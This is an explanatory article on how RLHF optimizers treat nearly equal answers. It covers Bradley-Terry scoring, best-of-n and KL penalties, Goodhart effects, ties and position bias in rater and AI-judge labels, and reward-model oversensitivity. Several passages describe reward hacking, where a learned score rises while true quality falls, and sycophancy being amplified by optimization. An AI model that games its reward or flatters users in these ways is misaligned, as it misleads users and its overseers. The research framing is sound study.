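# Strong optimizers acting on tiny or noisy preference differences

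## What goes wrong when an optimizer must choose between nearly equal options?

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down what makes one answer better than another. Instead, they train a second model to estimate it, and then steer the first model toward answers with high estimates, called learned scores. Many prompts have several answers of about the same quality, yet their learned scores differ a little, partly or wholly through error. A procedure that searches hard for the highest score acts on these small differences as well as on large ones. Whether this does harm, and what kind, is a question in the theory of AI training. Similar questions arose earlier in statistics and economics, where people have long had to choose among options using imperfect measurements.

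### Learned scores and how developers use them

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then train a reward model on human preferences, typically collected by asking people which of two answers to a prompt is better. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Near-equal answers should be common at this stage because a request for a summary, unlike a sum, can have more than one good answer.

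A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the learned score. True quality is how good the answer is by the standard the designers care about, and usually nobody observes it. The learned score equals true quality plus some error.

Training connects scores to human choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

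If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Because the formula uses only the gap between two scores, comparisons can identify differences between scores but not their absolute level, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any of these probabilities, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

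The language model under training is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. Developers can use a reward model to improve those answers in two ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy alone: the system draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, raising the probability of answers that score well. It usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximize is then

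average learned score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average of log(p/q) over the answers the trained policy gives, where p is an answer's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Liu and colleagues warn that without a penalty on this divergence, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

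Optimization strength is how strongly a procedure favors higher-scoring answers. It increases with a larger n in best-of-n or a smaller β in reinforcement learning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats n and β as two ways to control optimization strength, since both methods reweight the original policy's answers toward those with higher scores.

### Near-ties, noise and small bias

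Two answers form a near-tie when the difference in their true quality is zero or small compared with the error in their scores. Suppose one answer is truly better by 0.5, and the error in the measured gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. This pair is a near-tie, because the better answer gets the higher score only about 60% of the time. A pair with a true gap of just 0.1 is not a near-tie if the error has a standard deviation of 0.01, because the scores then put the answers in the right order practically always. A more accurate reward model can make the better answer clear in the first pair, but it can't do so when the true gap is exactly zero, because neither answer is better.

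Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that raises every score by the same amount is harmless, because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Errors can cause trouble only if they differ between answers. These errors are either noise, which favours no feature on average, or a small bias, which consistently favours a feature such as length or familiarity.

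The difference between noise and bias shows up over many prompts. Suppose each of a thousand prompts has a long answer and a short answer that are equally good. If their scores differ only by noise, the long answer scores higher on about 500 prompts, so always picking the higher score favors neither length. If the reward model adds 0.1 to every long answer and there is no noise, the long answer wins all thousand times. With the same bias, it wins about 840 times if the noise in the score gap has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 540 times if the standard deviation is 1. Noise can hide a small bias in any one comparison, but the surplus of long answers recurs on the next thousand prompts.

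"Noise" here means an error in the score that stays the same for a given answer. A reward model in ordinary use gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it twice does not average the error away. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the error as a fixed function of the answer that a policy can learn.

### Two equal answers, 0.1 apart

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the possible answers. Suppose the two answers are equally good, but the learned score for coffee is 0.1 higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 52.5% chance that a person prefers coffee. As a forecast of people's preferences, this is only slightly off, since the true figure is 50%.

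A rule that always takes the higher score picks coffee all 1,000 times. Best-of-n comes close to this with few draws. The table's figures are for a policy that suggests each drink half the time, with exact ties broken at random.

| Score gap in favour of coffee | People who prefer coffee, by Bradley-Terry | Coffee under best-of-8 | Coffee if the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
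| 0.04 | 51% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.6% | 100% |

Best-of-8 returns tea only when all eight draws are tea, which happens once in 256 times. The result depends on the sign of the gap but not its size, so a small error can reverse it. If the error had gone the other way, so that tea led by 0.1, the predicted preference for coffee would fall from 52.5% to 47.5%, but a rule that always picks the higher-scoring drink would switch from all coffee to all tea. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the gap does affect the result, and β determines how close it comes to all-or-nothing. Satisficing, which accepts any answer scoring above a threshold, would allow both drinks if both scores exceeded it.

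The row with a gap of 0.04 corresponds to a case that Xiao and colleagues discuss, in which 51% of human labelers prefer one answer, 49% prefer the other, and the reward model reflects this split accurately. Maximizing the score with no penalty still produces a policy that gives only the majority's answer. They call this result almost trivial, and mathematically it is, but it shows that a slight majority can become a unanimous one without any error in the reward model, purely because the procedure takes the maximum.

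### The idea that optimization amplifies

The general suspicion of this kind of procedure goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

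Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. The one most relevant to near-ties is regressional Goodhart. In their simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random error. Options with high measured values therefore tend to have both high true values and high errors, so the winner's score overstates its quality, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. This happens even when the error is unbiased, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid it. They add that Goodhart effects in general matter more as the measure is optimized more strongly. In the model's limiting case, where all options have the same true value, their scores differ only by error, so the optimizer selects on error alone.

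In the same simple model, items with a high measured value are still better on average than items picked at random, so selecting for error does not by itself mean selecting for worse answers. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes recent attempts to state formally when optimizing a proxy serves the intended goal and when it harms it.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking, in which the learned score rises while true quality stalls or falls, to three forces. Training compresses complicated human values into a simple score, optimization amplifies the flaws in that score, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. The second force, which they call "optimization amplification", is search pressure that drives a policy toward regions where the score is a poor guide,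 often because the evaluator was trained on few similar examples.

When options are nearly equal, an optimizer can amplify a scoring error without moving far from the original policy. Wahi defines amplification as an error that is rare in the original model's answers becoming common after optimization. In one of Wahi's toy cases, three answers have equal true quality, but the proxy overrates one of them by 1. The original policy gives each answer a third of the time, so its average score exceeds its true quality by about 0.33. A policy that gives the overrated answer 40% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.013 from the original, yet its overestimate rises to 0.4. Another policy moves much further, to a divergence of about 0.28, but it shifts probability to a correctly scored answer, and its overestimate falls to 0.15. The effect depends on whether the policy moves toward the error.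 True quality stays constant throughout, so the amplification causes no measured loss.

Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization can amplify a bias already in the score but does not create one. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they compared the average learned scores of 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then applied best-of-n to answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had. The experiment supports the claim that the sign of the score gap sets the direction of drift. It is weaker evidence about very small gaps, because the prompts were sorted by the sign of the gap and not its size. The two kinds of answer were also not nearly equal in quality, since correcting a falsehood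 is better than agreeing with it.

### Three possible harms

Choosing the worse of two options loses exactly the difference in their true quality. If coffee and tea are equally good, suggesting coffee because of an error of 0.1 loses nothing, even if the suggestion is repeated to a thousand people who like both. Anyone who thinks near-ties are a problem for AI training therefore has to explain where the loss comes from. There are three possible explanations, which rest on different assumptions.

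One problem is that the optimizer may choose an answer of lower true quality, because a large measurement error can hide a meaningful difference between options that look nearly equal. In the earlier case with a true gap of 0.5 and an error of standard deviation 2, the scores pick the worse answer about 40% of the time, for an average loss of 0.2 per choice. This loss comes from poor measurement, and choosing at random would lose slightly more. Optimization could add a further loss if near-ties form a chain. Suppose each extra paragraph lowers true quality by 0.02 but adds 0.1 to the learned score for length, so that the score rises by 0.08 overall. Each step looks like a choice between equals, but after twenty steps the answer is worse by 0.4 and its learned score is higher by 1.6, which is reward hacking through an accumulation of small changes. Whether real training runs follow such chains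 is an empirical question.

Another possible problem is a consistent drift toward an irrelevant feature. Each answer may be as good as the one it replaced, and the change is visible only across many answers, which may all have become longer or all use the same phrase. Such drift requires a small bias, because noise alone would push answers to different prompts in different directions. If the feature really is irrelevant, the drift may do no harm, but the habit could carry over to prompts where it makes answers worse, or become tiresome when it appears in every answer.

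The last problem is lost variety. Researchers call it mode collapse when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one of many acceptable answers. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse when a minority's views almost disappear from a model's answers. In their example, a restaurant chain is deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and wants to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. The chain cannot learn this from a model that always reports the majority's taste, even if each answer would satisfy most of the people who read it. Unlike drift, this loss can occur without any error in the scores. With the 51% majority, it occurred even though the reward model was exactly right.

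## How much can people's comparisons tell us when two answers are close?

When raters see no difference between two answers, or disagree about which is better, their votes carry little information about true quality, but training still turns those votes into a difference between the answers' scores.

### What a forced choice does to a tie

The two answers in a comparison usually come from a language model, and in some datasets another AI model judges them. Liu, Shi and Sun note that collecting comparisons is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) note in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that conventional datasets do not allow ties. A rater who finds two answers equal must still pick a winner, and later users of the dataset cannot tell that the choice was arbitrary.

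*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. The question was what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers said she was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and both scored 8.5. A version of the dataset prepared for training lists the answer ending in "Confidence: 95%" as preferred. Training on this pair rewards whatever distinguishes the two texts, including the confidence statement. One such label has little effect, and if the labels on tied pairs are random, their effects mostly cancel over many pairs.

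Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that a rater forced to choose between two equal answers picks each one half the time. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model then correctly gives those answers equal scores. But some raters also see no difference between unequal answers and split their votes evenly, so the model underestimates how much better the better answer is. In the paper's formula, if raters would call two equal answers a tie a third of the time, a true score gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.9.

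That shrinkage is mild, but the assumption behind it may not hold. Suppose raters who see no difference choose the longer answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 55% into a score gap of 0.2 in favour of the longer answer, even though none of these raters thought it was better. Raters' preference for familiar text could affect the scores in the same way.

### How common ties are

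Some datasets let people declare a tie. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public platform for comparing language models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% there among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median rose to 21.1% among pairs where the more popular model won no more than 60% of the decisive votes. Only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis were that close, so the second figure probably rests on few pairs. Guo and colleagues found a tie rate of 29.4% in a released set of Arena conversations. Their figure is not directly comparable with Lee's, because Lee took a median across heavily sampled model pairs and they counted every conversation. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave identical scores to both answers in 17.0% of pairs, and in 12.1% of pairs in the version prepared for training.

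Tie rates also depend on who is judging and how. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual raters' use of the tie option ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who used it more agreed less with the group, which suggests that they sometimes declared ties when other people could see a difference. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly had 94 people compare pairs of AI answers by rating each one from 1 to 100 and then naming a winner or a tie. Some participants read the answers and others heard them. When participants named a winner, their two ratings differed by an average of 42 points for readers and 28 for listeners. When they declared a tie, the difference was 3 to 4 points in both groups. A pair can therefore count as a tie in one medium and a win in the other.

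For datasets without a tie option, reward models provide an indirect check on how close two answers are. Binghai Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Liu, Ge and Zhu report that for many pairs the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers was close to zero. In one pair, the user had asked for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen answer included a question about what kind of running interested the user, and the rejected answer included one about what kind of program the user was looking for. The average gap was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. A single model would typically have scored the two answers about 0.2 apart, but which answer scored higher would have depended on the model.

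Two answers can differ in quality even when the average gap between them is near zero. In another of these pairs, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one answer was a list of themes and the other was a rambling paragraph about homelessness. Their average gap was also zero, but many readers would probably see a difference in quality. The ten models may have been unable to detect it.

### Agreement on close pairs

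Two 2026 studies found that people agree less often when two answers are close, as we would expect if close pairs are hard to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank long reports by six AI systems on computer science questions, with ties allowed. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Experts agreed 55.3% of the time on reports from the two best systems and 73.1% of the time on reports from the best and worst systems. The gap was larger for an automated judge, which matched the experts on 43.4% of the close comparisons and 83.7% of the distant ones.

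Part of this contrast comes from the study design, because Hwang and colleagues used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were close. Systems that end up far apart in a ranking tend to be those on which the rankers agreed. Broukhim and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting pairs by the difference between an AI model's ratings of the two answers. Where that difference was largest, one person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel of about nine people on 76–78% of prompts. Where it was smallest, one person's rating matched the panel on 49–52% of prompts, which is about chance. The panel's verdict is least reliable on those close pairs, so some of the mismatches may be errors by the panel.

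Averaging ratings from more people makes them more reliable. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in ratings come from the answers and near 0 when they come from the raters or chance. For written answers, it was 0.24 with one rater and 0.74 with about nine, just short of the level usually called good. The 0.74 figure covers all their pairs, and the closest pairs would need more raters to reach it.

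An even split can mean that people are indifferent or that they have firm but opposing preferences. Half of raters will choose coffee over tea if they all like both equally and pick at random, or if half always want coffee and half always want tea. In both cases, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time, and a Bradley-Terry model gives the drinks equal scores. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that repeating the question can separate these cases, because indifferent raters contradict their own earlier choice half the time and committed raters never do. The rate at which people disagree with each other, minus the rate at which they contradict themselves, measures lasting differences in taste. The method assumes that raters make a fresh judgment the second time instead of repeating an answer they remember.

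### Presentation order as a tie-breaker

A rater or AI judge who must choose without a clear reason may rely on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested this with summaries that four language models wrote of 200 newspaper articles. They kept the summaries to about the same length and showed each pair to four AI judges in both orders. When the judges had to choose one summary, swapping the order reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

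A judge that chose at random would also reverse itself half the time, so the direction of the reversals is better evidence of bias than their number. When the article came before the summaries, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on only 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it favoured the second position instead, by 25.5% to 7%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. Moving the article could therefore change which of two similar summaries won.

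Zarei and colleagues suggest that position determines the verdict when the judge can find little difference in quality. Their experiment does not test this directly, because nearly all the summaries were very similar and it had no comparison group of clearly unequal ones. The pairs with reversed verdicts were only negligibly more similar than the rest. A 2024 study by Lin Shi and colleagues provides more direct support. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it found that AI judges' position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

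People showed a smaller order effect in an experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, who presented answers one after the other. Raters scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher out of 100, whether they read or listened. This is close to the 3 or 4 points that separated answers in a declared tie, and far below the 28 or 42 points that separated a winner from a loser. An effect of this size could decide many close pairs but few clear ones. If developers randomize the order, the effect adds noise to the labels without favouring any kind of answer, but if one kind always comes second, the effect biases the labels in its favour.

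Letting AI judges answer "equal" did not reliably reduce order-dependent verdicts. In six of eight settings, Zarei and colleagues found more of them after adding the option, because many judges now said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option for only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet its order-dependent verdicts rose from 53% to 70%. When judges compared summaries on separate criteria, such as coherence, the combination of letting them answer "equal" and having them first write an analysis of each summary cut order-dependent verdicts by 44–65%. Much of this consistency came from judges calling the summaries equal in both orders, which they did in 51–67% of cases. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29%.

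### How many comparisons a near-tie needs

Even with unbiased raters, a slight preference takes many votes to detect. For the 52.5% preference for coffee over tea, chance moves the share observed in n independent votes by about 0.5/√n, its standard error. A test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting the 0.025 distance from 50% equal to 2.8 × 0.5/√n gives an n of about 3,100. Since n grows with the inverse square of that distance, halving the distance quadruples the number of votes needed.

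| True preference | Bradley-Terry score gap | Votes for an 80% chance of detection | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 3,100 | 4,200 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Lee uses the same formula, with a 90% chance of detection, to assess which evaluations of AI models are feasible. Among the 34 Arena pairs, the six closest had a median preference of about 57%, which takes roughly 500 decisive votes to confirm. Lee describes budgets of up to 500 votes as typical, and concludes that failure to find a difference often reflects too few votes rather than equal models. Lee also proves that when the difference is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, choosing which prompts to label cannot substantially reduce the number needed.

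Close contests also occurred outside chat. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the code that models write, 41% of model pairs were within 10 percentage points of an even split. For pairs of image generators compared on a single prompt, the share was 14%. These percentages are rough because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, an evenly matched pair would fall outside the 10-point range by chance about a third of the time.

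Lee's calculations mostly concern pairs of models, and two models can each win half the time even if every prompt has an obvious winner. The difficulty is usually greater for reward models, because a dataset may contain only one vote on a given pair of answers. In the Arena data that Lee analyzed, almost every vote on a given pair of models was about a different prompt.

Training a reward model pools evidence across pairs that have features in common. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, each between an answer with a numbered list and an answer without one. By the same formula, this is enough to detect a preference for lists even if people choose the answer with the list only 50.4% of the time. The dataset could still leave it unclear which of two particular answers is better. Comparison data can thus reveal slight general preferences more easily than they can settle individual near-ties,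 and a reward model may learn those preferences whether or not they are related to quality.

Collecting more votes also does not correct errors that raters share. Lee calculates that if the correlation between votes is 0.001, no number of them is worth more than 1,000 independent votes, which is too few to detect a 55% preference with 90% reliability. Lee found almost no such correlation between votes on the same prompt in the Arena data, but that check could not detect a bias shared by all raters on all prompts, which averaging more votes would not remove.

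### When everyone agrees about a trifle

Comparisons can also make a tiny difference look enormous. Nearly everyone who is offered a choice between $1.00 and $1.01 will take the extra cent. If 99% do, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of 4.6. If 99.9% do, the gap is 6.9, and if everyone does, no finite gap is large enough. A choice between $1 and $1,000 would produce the same numbers. The formula estimates the size of a difference from how often people agree, which works only if agreement rises in a regular way with the size of the difference.

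If people split evenly between a dollar and a mango, the formula gives the two equal scores. Since $1.01 scores 4.6 higher than a dollar, it must also score 4.6 higher than the mango. The model would then predict that 99% of people prefer $1.01 to a mango, but one more cent would change hardly anyone's mind. The two sums of money are easy to compare because they differ in only one respect. The same is true of an answer and a copy of it with a typo corrected.

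*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) makes the same point about robot-like agents that learn routes from comparisons. An expert prefers a safe route to a bad one, and the bad one to a slightly worse one. Each judgment counts as a single win, although the first difference is large and the second is small. The paper concludes that Bradley-Terry suits cases where the preferences are similarly significant.

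For language models, this line of criticism goes back to Azar and colleagues, who in 2023 examined direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes their argument that when preferences are unanimous or nearly so, DPO overfits to them and effectively ignores the KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. The inferred score gap can grow without limit, so it can outweigh any fixed penalty. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues also suggested that a separate reward model provides some restraint.

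Their alternative, identity preference optimization, maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answers to those of a fixed comparison policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. Suppose the reference and comparison policies each give two answers half the time, and the penalty weight is 1. If everyone prefers the first answer, the new policy gives it about 62% of the time. With Bradley-Terry scores and the same penalty, the new policy would always give the first answer. The bounded objective keeps a tiny improvement from counting as an infinite one, but it still treats a unanimous preference for gaining one cent the same as one for gaining a thousand dollars.

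If only one rater compares a pair of answers, the winner gets 100% of the votes, whether the rater saw a huge difference, noticed a corrected typo or tossed a coin. Asking raters how much better an answer is would help to distinguish these cases, and Broukhim and colleagues recommend numerical ratings for spoken answers partly because they preserve the strength of a preference. But people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters in the same study agreed more closely when they compared two items directly.

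## Do reward models give equal scores to equally good answers?

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four popular reward models and found that the models usually give equally good answers clearly different scores, even though they are very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They call this oversensitivity. Comparisons carry little information about which of two close answers is better, but a reward model trained on them could still handle near-ties sensibly by giving both answers almost the same score.

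### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues describe a reward model with two probabilities. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Because two decimal numbers almost never match exactly, both definitions include a tolerance ε, and a score gap of ε or less counts as a tie:

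discriminative ability = P(score of A > score of B + ε, given that A is better than B)

specificity = P(|score of A − score of B| ≤ ε, given that A and B are equally good)

Raising ε increases specificity but lowers discriminative ability, because some real differences then count as ties.

Ordinary accuracy is an average of accuracy on unequal pairs and accuracy on tied pairs, weighted by how common each kind is in the test. Suppose a reward model ranks 98% of unequal pairs correctly but never gives equal answers equal scores. If 20% of the test pairs are true ties, the model's accuracy is 78%. If none are, its accuracy is 98%, and the test cannot detect the problem.

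Most benchmarks for reward models mainly test whether a model can tell a better answer from a worse one, not whether it gives equal scores to equally good answers. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, pairs answers that should have a clear winner. In one part, the preferred answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, which has a win rate of 97.7% in a standard evaluation, and the rejected ones come from Alpaca 7B, which has a win rate of 26.5%. Even a part labelled "hard" pairs answers from a model that wins 95% of the time with answers from one that wins 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because it sets one correct answer against three incorrect ones, but five of its six domains still have exactly one right choice. The best reward models score 94% on the older benchmark and 84% on the newer one.

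### Six winners at Wimbledon

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate oversensitivity with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They tested six correct answers (the two singles champions and the four men's and women's doubles champions) and two wrong ones. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3. It gave Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah, the men's doubles champions, −15.4 and −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, higher than Farah's score.

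Only the gaps between scores matter, so the negative signs can be ignored. The gaps here are very large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Djokovic's 18-point lead over Farah implies that fewer than one person in 60 million would prefer the answer "Robert Farah".

Skywork V1 gave Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Barbora Strýcová −1.7, although they won the women's doubles as a team. Someone who asks this question may well have a singles champion in mind, so "Djokovic" could be a slightly better answer, but that cannot explain a gap between doubles partners. A second reward model, ArmoRM, scored Hsieh and Strýcová almost equally, at 0.042 and 0.048 on its much narrower scale, but it placed both Cabal (0.031) and Farah (0.032) below Sock (0.035).

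The eight names form 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and 16 pairs of equally good or equally bad answers. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 correctly separates 10 of the 12 unequal pairs (83% discriminative ability) and ties 4 of the 16 equal pairs (25% specificity). With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM correctly separates 7 of the 12 (58%) and ties 3 of the 16 (19%).

### Why perfect ranking does not produce ties

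A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still almost never give equally good answers the same score. To show this, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that true quality comes in whole steps, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. They also assume that the learned score is true quality plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and +½.

An answer that is one step better scores 1 point higher before errors. The errors can reduce this lead by slightly less than 1 at most, so the better answer always scores higher, and discriminative ability at zero tolerance is 100%. The scores of two equally good answers differ only by their errors, which are practically never identical, so specificity at zero tolerance is 0%.

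With a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the result depends on the difference between the two errors. This difference has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1 with its peak at zero. The chance that it exceeds a positive value t is the area of the triangle's tail, (1 − t)²/2.

- When one answer is a step better, the score gap is 1 plus the difference in errors. The gap fails to exceed ε only if that difference is below −(1 − ε), which has probability ε²/2. Discriminative ability is therefore 1 − ε²/2.
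- When the answers are equal, the gap is just the difference in errors. It exceeds ε in one direction or the other with probability (1 − ε)². Specificity is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)², or ε(2 − ε).

The average of the two is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It peaks at ε = 2/3, where it equals 5/6.

| Tolerance ε, in quality steps | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
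| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 99% | 79% |

No tolerance gets both properties right in this model, but rounding each score to the nearest whole step would. Viswanathan and colleagues propose reward clustering, a remedy based on this idea.

The 5/6 ceiling depends on the error being as large as it can be without changing the ranking. If the error never exceeded a quarter of a step, equal answers would always score less than half a step apart and unequal answers more than half a step apart, so a tolerance of half a step would sort every pair correctly. The result at zero tolerance is more general, because any continuous error, however small, gives equal answers different scores. It applies to any rule that always picks the higher score, since such a rule has zero tolerance.

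The paper also covers errors that follow a bell curve. These have no upper limit, so ranking is no longer perfect. If a quality step is four times the error's standard deviation, the reward model ranks 99.8% of unequal pairs correctly at zero tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, its discriminative ability is 99.5% and its specificity is 22%, similar to the results in the table.

### If quality does not come in steps

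Much of this argument depends on the assumption that quality comes in steps. Viswanathan and colleagues defend it by pointing out that people cannot perceive very small differences between answers. But this limit does not sort answers into classes, because a reader may see no difference between drafts A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer A to C. Whole-number quality levels cannot represent this, since if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C.

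If quality varies continuously, two different answers almost never have exactly the same quality, so specificity applies to practically no pairs and accuracy is the same as discriminative ability. The reward model also no longer ranks every pair correctly. With the same uniform error, it misranks a pair with a true quality gap g below 1 with probability (1 − g)²/2, which is 0.5% for a gap of 0.9, 12.5% for a gap of 0.5 and about 40% for a gap of 0.1.

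Small score differences carry some information in this case, since the higher-scoring answer is still better about 60% of the time when the true gap is 0.1. Oversensitivity then means a score gap much larger than the difference in quality, rather than any gap at all. The step assumption suits questions with right and wrong answers, but it suits essays and summaries less well, and developers need reward models most for those tasks.

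### The Ties test

Ties, one of the six domains in the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, tests how reward models score equally good answers. It contains 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. The researchers wrote these 102 prompts, with help from AI models, so that each has several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven.

A reward model passes the accuracy part of a Ties prompt if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. It passes the margin part if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Accuracy counts for 60% of the Ties score and margin for 40%.

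A reward model can pass the margin part even if it is quite oversensitive. Suppose the best wrong answer scores 0 and three correct answers score 5, 7 and 9. The model passes because the gap between the wrong answer and the lowest-scoring correct one is 5, while the largest gap between correct answers is 4. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 4 implies that 98% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

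Malik and colleagues average the six domains equally, so Ties makes up a sixth of the overall score, and its margin part makes up about 7%. Viswanathan and colleagues put the share of Ties at a sixteenth, which does not fit equal weighting. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on AI judges, left Ties out because the domain did not fit its evaluation setting.

An AI judge can do well on Ties without giving equally good answers equal scores, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) shows. Its judge rated answers from 1 to 5 on several criteria. When the judge wrote out whole-number ratings, 14.7% of the pairs in a large dataset tied. No pairs tied when each rating was instead the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. These averaged ratings still scored 83% on Ties, against 73% for the judge's most probable whole numbers.

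Viswanathan and colleagues therefore applied their own definitions to the Ties prompts. They treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and counted two answers as tied if their scores were within 10% of the spread.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts passing accuracy part | Prompts passing margin part |
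|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

All four models were oversensitive on more than half of the equal pairs, but they did better than chance. If scores were spread evenly over the whole range regardless of quality, about 19% of pairs would fall within 10% of each other. A wider tolerance would raise specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues chose 10% because it gave the unmodified reward models their best results in most settings.

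Some of the measured oversensitivity may be reasonable. "Brown" and "Tuesday" are both wrong answers to the rainbow question, but scoring "Tuesday" lower reduces a reward model's specificity. The prompts are also short factual questions, so the percentages may not hold for longer answers.

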